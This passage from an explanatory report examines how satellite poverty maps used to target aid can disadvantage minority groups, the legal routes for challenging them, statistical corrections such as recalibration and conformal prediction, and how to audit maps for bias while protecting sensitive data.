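- a survey showing that the programme reached fewer of the minority's poor members than of other people who were equally poor

In *D.H. v Czech Republic* (2007), which concerned Roma children sent to special schools, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that reliable statistics can be enough to require the government to justify an unequal outcome. The hardest part of challenging a poverty map would be getting those statistics, because few poor people could pay for a survey and existing surveys often lack the necessary data on ethnicity.

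The government could easily show a legitimate aim, since the programme exists to reach poor people on a limited budget. It would then have to explain why it used this map. Togo had a strong argument in 2020 because it was responding to an emergency and could not have used a proxy means test. As in *Walker*, a temporary arrangement is easier to defend than a permanent one, so a government that still used an emergency map years later, without collecting better data, would have a weaker case.

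It would also have to consider less harmful alternatives, such as visiting doubtful districts, allowing appeals or using separate thresholds for urban and rural places. A comparison with its previous method would help only if the comparison covered the affected group.

A group can also lose out when the data are nearly perfect, as Igbo speakers did in the simulated Nigerian programme. The legal question would then be whether the government could reasonably have selected households instead of whole districts.

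In Britain, public bodies must also consider equality before they act. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the police had breached this duty by not doing all they reasonably could to check whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased. A British council that adopted a poverty map without checking how it affected different groups could lose a legal challenge on the same ground.

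### Aid from a UN agency

If a UN food or refugee agency wrongly leaves someone out, that person is much less likely to get a court to hear the case. Under a 1946 convention, the UN is immune from legal proceedings unless it waives that immunity. A US appeals court upheld this immunity in 2016, in a suit by victims of a cholera epidemic in Haiti over UN peacekeepers' role in starting it. Other agencies in the UN system have similar immunity.

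Humanitarian agencies still commit to impartiality, which means giving aid according to need alone, regardless of race, sex, religion or similar traits. A map that consistently missed a poor minority would be hard to reconcile with that commitment, whatever the reason for its errors.

In practice, people who miss out can complain through the agency's hotline or local committees, and community groups can complain to its evaluators or donors. The World Bank, which is formally part of the UN system, has a more independent procedure. Two or more people who believe that a project it finances has harmed them can ask its Inspection Panel to investigate whether the Bank followed its own policies, but the panel cannot order compensation.

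The evidence would be much the same as for a government programme, but the agency would probably hold nearly all of it. In a war zone, nobody may have surveyed the excluded areas for years. The agency could cite the urgency, the danger of sending staff and the lack of other data. To justify the map, it would also need to show that it had looked for signs that the map excluded particular groups, for example by interviewing families just outside the selected areas, and had corrected the errors it found.

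If the government helped to choose the areas, it would remain responsible under human rights law for its own part in the decision.

### A lender that scores applicants by location

A private lender might use a map's estimate of neighbourhood wealth when deciding whether to approve a loan. The lender's position is different because the estimate affects named individuals and the lender usually has other information about them.

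Finland's discrimination tribunal considered a similar practice in 2018. A credit company had refused credit to an online shopper because of a statistical score based on his age, sex, first language and place of residence, without assessing his own income or finances. The tribunal found unlawful discrimination and prohibited the practice. Its reasoning would apply to any lender that judged an applicant mainly by what other people in the area were like, although the case involved no satellite map and location was only one part of the score.

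In the EU, an applicant from an ethnic minority could use the Race Equality Directive, which covers services such as credit. The claim would have to identify a particular ethnic group, so evidence that a map disadvantages "minorities" in general might fail. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court of Justice found no ethnic discrimination where a Danish lender had asked for extra identification from a customer born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, because country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin.

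In the United States, a mortgage applicant can bring a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, but an applicant for a car loan would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's new interpretation of the credit law. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders to keep doing disparate-impact analysis, partly because many state laws still require it, and to watch for proxy discrimination. Deliberately using location as a substitute for race is intentional discrimination, which remains illegal under every law in the table.

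The applicant would need to show that the lender rejected people from one group more often than people from other groups who were equally likely to repay. Lenders hold the repayment data, but they may not know their customers' ethnicity. American mortgage lenders have to collect data on race, while lenders offering most other consumer credit are generally not allowed to ask about it.

Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim, but the lender would have to show that neighbourhood wealth improves its predictions after accounting for each applicant's income, debts and payment history. If neighbourhood wealth adds little, leaving it out would be an obvious alternative. The lender would have a better argument for using it to assess applicants with no credit history, especially if the map allowed the lender to approve people it would otherwise reject.

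### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires checks on high-risk AI systems before anyone complains. These systems include those that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and those that assess people's creditworthiness.

Developers of such systems must manage risks, examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and account for the geographical setting where the system will be used. They must also document the system, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible. Before first using the system, public bodies and lenders must assess its effects on fundamental rights, including which groups it is likely to affect. People can ask for an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them.

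In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Discrimination law applies in the meantime.

A lender's scoring system clearly falls within the list if it uses a map to rate individual applicants. A map that only ranks districts is a less certain case, because the Act refers to evaluating the eligibility of people. If living in a selected district is enough to qualify, a court could reasonably decide that the map evaluates people's eligibility. If officials use the map only to decide where to send interviewers, it probably does not. The Act has little effect on the programmes that now use these maps, because it does not normally cover a system that an African government uses at home.

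### Unfairness that the law does not reach

Many harmful errors are not unlawful discrimination because they don't put a protected group at a disadvantage. If a map selects one of two equally poor villages with the same mix of ethnicity, religion and age, families in the other lose money they need, but the loss doesn't fall more heavily on any protected group. The same is true of errors that fall on poor people at random, however many there are.

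An error that affects a whole region may also not count as indirect discrimination. If a map of England underestimated rural poverty, most of the people who lost out would be white, and living in the countryside would not give them a claim. Older people, who are overrepresented there, might have a claim, but the gap between age groups would be small, and a court might not regard it as a particular disadvantage.

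A large disparity can also be lawful if the government has justified it. The families who miss out are still poor, and officials may have good reason to help them even though no court would order it.

Poverty itself is seldom a protected characteristic, but Part 1 of the *Equality Act 2010* requires public bodies in Scotland (since 2018) and Wales (since 2021) to consider how their major decisions could reduce inequalities caused by social and economic disadvantage. A Welsh council using a poverty map for such a decision would have to consider poor villages that the map might miss, whoever lived in them. If the council failed to do so, the villagers would have no right to compensation under this duty.

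## What corrections can and cannot do

Officials who find that a poverty map favours cities or the countryside can adjust its results, replace the model, add other data or send people to check. Researchers have tested several of these options, and some reduce urban-rural errors. None of the tests on poverty maps measured whether a correction helped a protected group.

### Shifting averages and splitting the cut-off

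Aiken and colleagues tested two kinds of recalibration in their ten countries. Mean calibration adds one constant to every urban prediction and another to every rural one, so that each group's average prediction matches its average measured wealth. Setting separate cut-offs leaves the predictions unchanged but fixes how many urban and rural places the programme selects. The researchers based those numbers on the urban-rural split among the poorest fifth of places in the training data.

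The earlier example of three villages and three city districts shows how the methods differ. The map puts the villages' average wealth 5 points too high and the city districts' 5 points too low.

| | True wealth | Original map | After mean calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village A | 10 | 34 | 29 |
| Village B | 30 | 35 | 30 |
| Village C | 50 | 36 | 31 |
| City district D | 20 | 44 | 49 |
| City district E | 40 | 45 | 50 |
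| City district F | 90 | 46 | 51 |

The two poorest places are A and D. Mean calibration makes both averages correct, but a programme that selects the two places with the lowest scores would still choose villages A and B. With separate cut-offs, it would choose one village and one city district, A and D.

Separate cut-offs based on official urban labels brought the rural share of aid close to the correct figure in all ten countries, with any remaining difference within the margin of error. This result was likely because each survey was split at random, which gives the training and test places about the same mix of urban and rural poverty. The cut-offs would be less accurate for a government using an old survey if poverty had since shifted towards cities.

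Mean calibration often brought the rural share closer to the correct figure too, and it raised R² and rank correlation by up to 0.02. But it increased aid to rural places across the countries. This made the allocation worse in the Philippines and the United States, where the maps already gave rural places too much. In Mexico, it turned a small shortfall in rural aid into an excess.

Mean calibration can overshoot because it widens the gap between urban and rural predictions without widening the spread within each group. In the invented country, urban places should make up 18% of the programme. Suppose a map shrinks the group averages from ±0.5 to ±0.3 and also halves the spread within each group. The two errors partly cancel, and urban places make up 14% of the programme. Mean calibration corrects only the averages, which lowers the urban share to 3%.

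Neither method changes how places are ranked within cities or within the countryside, where most of the mistakes probably are. Selecting the right number of urban places therefore does not guarantee the urban poor an equal chance of aid. Suppose 80 of the 100 poorest places are rural and 20 are urban, and a programme selects the same number of each but correctly identifies 70% of the poor rural places and only 50% of the poor urban ones. If the poor members of one ethnic group are 40 percentage points more likely to live in urban places than those of another, they would be about 8 points less likely to receive aid.

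### Why predicted urban labels do not help

Both kinds of recalibration need a reliable urban or rural label for every place on the map, including places no survey team has visited. Aiken and colleagues also tried labels predicted from the satellite images. With these labels, mean calibration brought no significant improvement in most countries, and separate cut-offs did not improve the allocation either.

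They suggest that the predicted label may add little because it is so closely related to the wealth prediction. The algebra supports this. The wealth model predicts $b + w\cdot x_i$ from the image features $x_i$. If the estimate of how urban a place looks is also a weighted sum of those features, $a + v\cdot x_i$, then adding $c$ times that estimate to the wealth prediction gives

$$(b + ca) + (w + cv)\cdot x_i$$

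This is another weighted sum of the same features, and the regression already found the sum that best fits the training data. Turning the estimate into a yes-or-no label makes the adjustment less smooth but adds no new information about the place.

A predicted label can make an error worse. If a poor, crowded village looks like a town, the wealth model will probably overestimate its wealth. The label model will probably classify it as urban, and mean calibration will then raise its predicted wealth further, whereas the official label would have lowered it.

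A useful urban or rural label must therefore come from a source other than the images. Census offices usually keep lists of urban and rural places, though these can be years out of date, as in Sri Lanka. Aiken and colleagues also suggest increasingly detailed global estimates, but those based on built-up area in satellite images may share the wealth model's errors.

### Undoing shrinkage without a new survey

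In their 2025 work on debiasing, Pettersson and colleagues corrected shrinkage towards the mean without using urban labels or new survey data. They set aside some surveyed places, used them to estimate the line $\hat{y} = ky + m$ that links true and predicted wealth, and then reversed it:

$$\hat{y}^{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\hat{y}-m}{k}$$

In the earlier example, this correction would move the village's prediction from 16 points below the average back to about 20. A more flexible version, Tweedie's correction, adjusts each prediction according to how common similar predictions are. For district averages, it raised $k$ from 0.83 to 0.90 and cut the typical error from 2.67 to 2.39 points on the 100-point wealth index.

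These corrections help when a programme uses a fixed poverty line or when researchers measure the effect of an aid project. The linear version does not help a programme that serves the poorest fifth of places, because it does not change how places rank.

Stretching the scale also magnifies random errors. For a least-squares model, where $k$ equals R², the corrected predictions have an R² of $2 - 1/R^2$, so an R² of 0.75 falls to 0.67. Pettersson and colleagues found a similar drop in R² when they trained models to avoid shrinkage from the start, using a method that penalises average errors within each fifth of the wealth distribution. Those models had a $k$ of 0.99, but their R² fell from about 0.75 to between 0.67 and 0.70. Full correction would reduce an R² of 0.5, roughly the level in India, the Philippines and the United States, to about zero.

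### Models that look for more than buildings

A better model could in principle fix what recalibration cannot, the order of places within cities and within the countryside. Park, Lee and colleagues tried to build one for cities in *Learning Multidimensional Urban Poverty Representation with Satellite Imagery*. They trained three separate networks on very detailed images, each to recognise a different aspect of poverty:

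- how far a place is from hospitals, schools, banks and city halls
- the average floor area of its buildings, which tends to be small in informal settlements
- its brightness at night

Bright factories and ports can make a poor area look prosperous. To reduce this, the researchers used the building network to find the parts of each image that mattered least for housing, and blurred them before training the network on night lights. They then combined the features from all three networks to predict poverty.

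The researchers tested the model in 96 districts of Phnom Penh, 41 of Dhaka and 102 of Cape Town. Its R² was higher than that of the best of five other methods in all three cities: 0.489 against 0.445 in Phnom Penh, 0.324 against 0.297 in Dhaka and 0.608 against 0.589 in Cape Town. Leaving out any one of the three networks lowered R² in Phnom Penh to about 0.47, so no single aspect accounted for the gain. When they trained the model in one city and tested it in another, the average correlation was only 0.38, though the night-lights method did worse, at 0.32.

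The gains are modest, and each test in Dhaka used only about eight districts. The bigger problem is that Park and colleagues predicted the number of poor people in each district, which is the poverty rate multiplied by the population. A model can do this fairly well by estimating the population. The paper shows districts of Phnom Penh with very different population densities but similar poverty rates, so predicting the rate would have been a better test of whether the model detects poverty.

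*Mitigating Urban-Rural Disparities in Contrastive Representation Learning with Satellite Imagery* (Zhang and Chunara, 2024) presents a method meant to remove urban-rural differences from the image features themselves. Its model labels each pixel as road, building, forest or another type of land cover, and does not predict poverty. Such models often recognise straight, paved roads but miss the winding dirt tracks that are more common in the countryside.

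During training, a second set of small networks used the main network's features to predict whether an image was urban or rural. The researchers penalised the main network when these predictions were correct. They applied the penalty at several layers because removing the urban-rural information only from the final layer left much of it in the earlier ones. The table shows the results for one of the two training methods they tested. Accuracy measures how well the predicted area of each land-cover type overlaps with the true area, and the gap is a percentage of the lower group's accuracy.

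| | China, before | China, after | Slovenia, before | Slovenia, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban-rural gap | 16.5% | 12.7% | 15.0% | 7.6% |
| Accuracy in the worse-served group | 0.498 | 0.508 | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.539 | 0.540 | 0.220 | 0.225 |

Zhang and Chunara narrowed the gap without losing accuracy, but the same method could do harm on a poverty map. A land-cover model can identify a road without information about whether it is in a village or a city, but wealth differs between the two. If a poverty model lost all information about how urban a place is, it would predict the same average wealth for urban and rural places. In the invented country, urban places would then make up half of the programme instead of 18%. A poverty model trained this way would need the official urban label added back afterwards, so it would depend on good labels, as recalibration does.

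### Adding surveys and phone records

More survey data should help most where there is little or none. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports on a wealth model for Africa. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with measured wealth in validation data from the countries it was trained on, and 0.83 in ten countries it was not trained on (squared correlations of 0.75 and 0.69). The drop in accuracy can be much larger in some regions, such as Sri Lanka's Northern Province.

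Extra surveys will not help much if rich and poor places look the same in the images. Algama and colleagues suggest checking whether more data would help before paying for a large survey. They would keep the same test districts, add training districts a few at a time, and see whether errors keep falling for the groups with the worst results. They have not yet done this.

A small new survey can also correct a group's average. Suppose a map gives a minority's villages an average wealth score of 40, and a survey of a random sample of them finds that the map is 6 points too high on average. The corrected average is 34. This method, called prediction-powered inference, gives a reliable figure for the group but does not show which of its villages are poorest.

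Phone records add information that images lack, such as how much people call and travel and what kind of handset they own. Algama and colleagues compared data sources by how many of Sri Lanka's poorest areas a model found using each one.

| | 25 poorest districts | 100 poorest divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Phone and satellite data | 86% | 55% |
| Satellite data only | 69% | 44% |
| Phone data only | 67% | 34% |

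The phone records may not account for all of the improvement, because the combined model also used image features from a neural network that the satellite-only model lacked. Combining the data also did not solve the problem of ranking places within cities, where the rank correlation with measured wealth was 0.52, compared with 0.76 in rural areas. Part of the reason may be that the model was trained on an index of possessions that classed no urban division as poor.

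Phone data can also introduce new errors. The records cover the area around each mobile tower, which is larger in the countryside, and they leave out people without phones. If a poor family has no phone, averaging its neighbours' records does not make up for the missing data.

The Sri Lankan satellite data included a map of where ethnic groups live. The map could improve accuracy if some groups are poorer for reasons that images do not show, but it also lets the model score places directly by their residents' ethnicity. Algama and colleagues say such features need a clear justification and an audit for discriminatory effects.

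Some plausible corrections achieve almost nothing. To help the model detect poor divisions surrounded by richer ones, Algama and colleagues added features that measured how much each division differed from its eight nearest neighbours. The share of the poorest quarter that the model identified rose by only 0.17 percentage points.

Household visits can correct errors that no model would find. Algama and colleagues propose using a map to decide where to send surveyors and outreach workers. Aid decisions would then be based on recent household evidence and consultation, and people could appeal them. They say a low predicted need should never be enough to exclude a family. They have not tested this process, and its success would depend on whether visits also reached areas the map wrongly ranked as rich.

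### Sending surveyors where the map is unsure

Visiting every neighbourhood is too expensive, so Pettersson and colleagues (2026) developed a way to decide which ones to visit. Their model predicts a wealth range for each neighbourhood, but at first the ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only 79.5% of the time. They corrected this with a technique called conformal prediction. They measured how far the ranges missed in surveyed neighbourhoods kept out of training, then widened all ranges by the margin needed to reach 90%.

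One study classified neighbourhoods as above or below a poverty line and calibrated separately for each kind of mistake, placing a neighbourhood above the line when it was below, or the reverse. The model made a decision only when it was confident enough, and otherwise returned "indeterminate". With a line at 20 points and a 5% limit on each kind of mistake, it classified 69% of neighbourhoods, compared with 34% using standard conformal ranges.

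They then built an aid programme, SAFE, around this rule. It gives aid directly to neighbourhoods confidently classified as below the line, gives none to those confidently classified as above it, and surveys the rest if the surveys are worth their cost. In simulations for 17 African countries, SAFE delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood, on average, than surveying everywhere or giving something to everyone.

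Pettersson and colleagues do not report separate error rates for urban and rural places, but do describe where SAFE sends aid and surveyors. Aid mostly goes directly to poorer rural areas, and dense city centres mostly get none. Surveyors often go to smaller cities, the edges of cities and some rural pockets, including thinly populated parts of Nigeria's relatively wealthy south-east. The surveys should help the urban poor in places where the model's predictions are uncertain, but not in a slum that it classifies as well off with high confidence.

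The limit on mistakes applies to all eligible neighbourhoods together, so a small group can have a high error rate even when the programme meets the limit. Suppose 1,000 neighbourhoods are eligible, 900 rural and 100 urban, and the programme wrongly excludes 20 rural and 30 urban ones. It meets its 5% limit but misses about 2% of the eligible rural neighbourhoods and 30% of the urban ones. The researchers say that calibrating separately for each group could probably fix this if data on the groups exist. They also recommend a small, recent survey in each region, because the guarantee holds only if the calibration data resemble the places where the programme operates.

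Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, do test urban and rural places separately, with African wealth data from 2014 to 2016. Ranges calibrated on only one kind of place covered as few as about 60% of true values in the other, against a target of 90%. Their method checks each possible wealth value against both the urban and the rural calibration data, and keeps the value if it is plausible in either:

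$$p(y) = \max\{p_{\text{urban}}(y),\; p_{\text{rural}}(y)\} \ge 0.1$$

Coverage was then close to 90% even in the group with the lower coverage. Unlike recalibration, the method needs urban labels only for the surveyed places used in calibration, not for every place on the map. But it gives wider ranges. If a place's wealth would plausibly be 15 to 40 as a village and 35 to 60 as a town, the combined range is 15 to 60, and an aid programme would probably have to send surveyors.

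Yang and Jin got similar results when they used race instead of urbanisation in data on Americans' use of medical care. Mapmakers could use the same approach for ethnic groups without recording the ethnicity of everyone on the map. But even with equal coverage, a group with wider ranges may have to wait longer for a survey and for aid.

### Testing for harm to protected groups

Aiken and colleagues recommend checking every map for bias before using it. A test for harm to protected groups would have these steps:

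- Choose a household survey that the map's developers did not use for training, or predict each surveyed place's wealth with a model trained without that place.
- Record each person's ethnicity, religion, age, sex and disability, and measure consumption as well as possessions, since an asset index can hide urban poverty.
- Apply the programme's actual cut-off and budget, and count the poor members of each group that it misses, separately in urban and rural places.
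- Repeat the count using the survey's own wealth figures in place of the map, to see how much of the gap comes from selecting whole places.
- Repeat it again using the method that the government would otherwise choose.
- Run all of these checks again after any correction.

The last step matters because a correction that narrows the urban-rural gap can widen the gap between groups. In this invented example, each group has 100 poor members, and the programme reaches 84 people in total both before and after the correction.

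| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Poor members in rural places | 80 | 40 |
| Poor members in urban places | 20 | 60 |
| Rural members reached before | 36 (45%) | 24 (60%) |
| Urban members reached before | 6 (30%) | 18 (30%) |
| **Total reached before** | **42** | **42** |
| Rural members reached after | 28 (35%) | 20 (50%) |
| Urban members reached after | 9 (45%) | 27 (45%) |
| **Total reached after** | **37** | **47** |

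Before the correction, the programme reached 50% of the rural poor and 30% of the urban poor. The correction made coverage more even, at 40% and 45% respectively. But the groups' original totals were equal only because group A's larger rural population made up for its worse treatment in the villages. Moving aid to cities removed that advantage and left the unequal treatment in place. Auditors who checked only the original totals would have missed the problem, and comparing only urban and rural coverage would have led them to judge the correction a success.

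A reliable audit also needs a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between reaching 50% of one group's poor and 40% of another's, the usual formula for each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.5\times0.5+0.4\times0.6]}{(0.5-0.4)^2} \approx 384$$

For a programme that selects whole places, this means about 384 places per group, not 384 households. Everyone in a village gets the same result, so interviewing 25 families there tells an auditor little more about which places the map selects than interviewing one. An auditor should therefore visit many places and interview fewer households in each. If a minority's poor members live in only 100 of the surveyed places, the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 15 percentage points or more, even with plenty of data on everyone else.

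### The risk of collecting sensitive data

An audit like this requires information that can endanger people. In Rwanda, identity cards that recorded ethnicity helped killers find Tutsi victims during the 1994 genocide. A government may leave ethnicity out of its surveys to protect minorities or to avoid evidence that it treats them badly. Either way, without the data nobody can measure whether a map excludes them.

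The risk depends partly on who holds the data and how much they collect. An audit needs ethnicity only for a sample of households, and the agency that pays the aid never has to see it. An independent statistical office could ask people to state their ethnicity voluntarily, match the answers to the programme's choices, and publish only the share of each group that the programme missed. This is much safer than adding ethnicity to a national register of poor families, although some people will refuse to answer, and those most afraid of the government may be the likeliest to do so.

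Algama and colleagues warn that people can sometimes be identified from phone records even after names are removed, and that averaging the records by area gives no formal guarantee of privacy. They also warn that a published map can stigmatise a community even if it contains no data on individuals. They recommend limits on access to the data, on how long organisations keep it and on what they use it for. They also recommend independent oversight and a ban on surveillance and commercial profiling.

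Differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures, gives a formal privacy guarantee but makes small groups harder to study. Suppose the noise typically changes a count by five. If a programme missed 40 of a group's 100 poor members in the sample, the published rate would typically fall between 35% and 45%, which is still useful. If it missed 8 of 20, the rate could be from 15% to 65%. For very small minorities, interviewing families and community groups in the places the map left out may be the only safe way to find out whether the programme missed their poor members.
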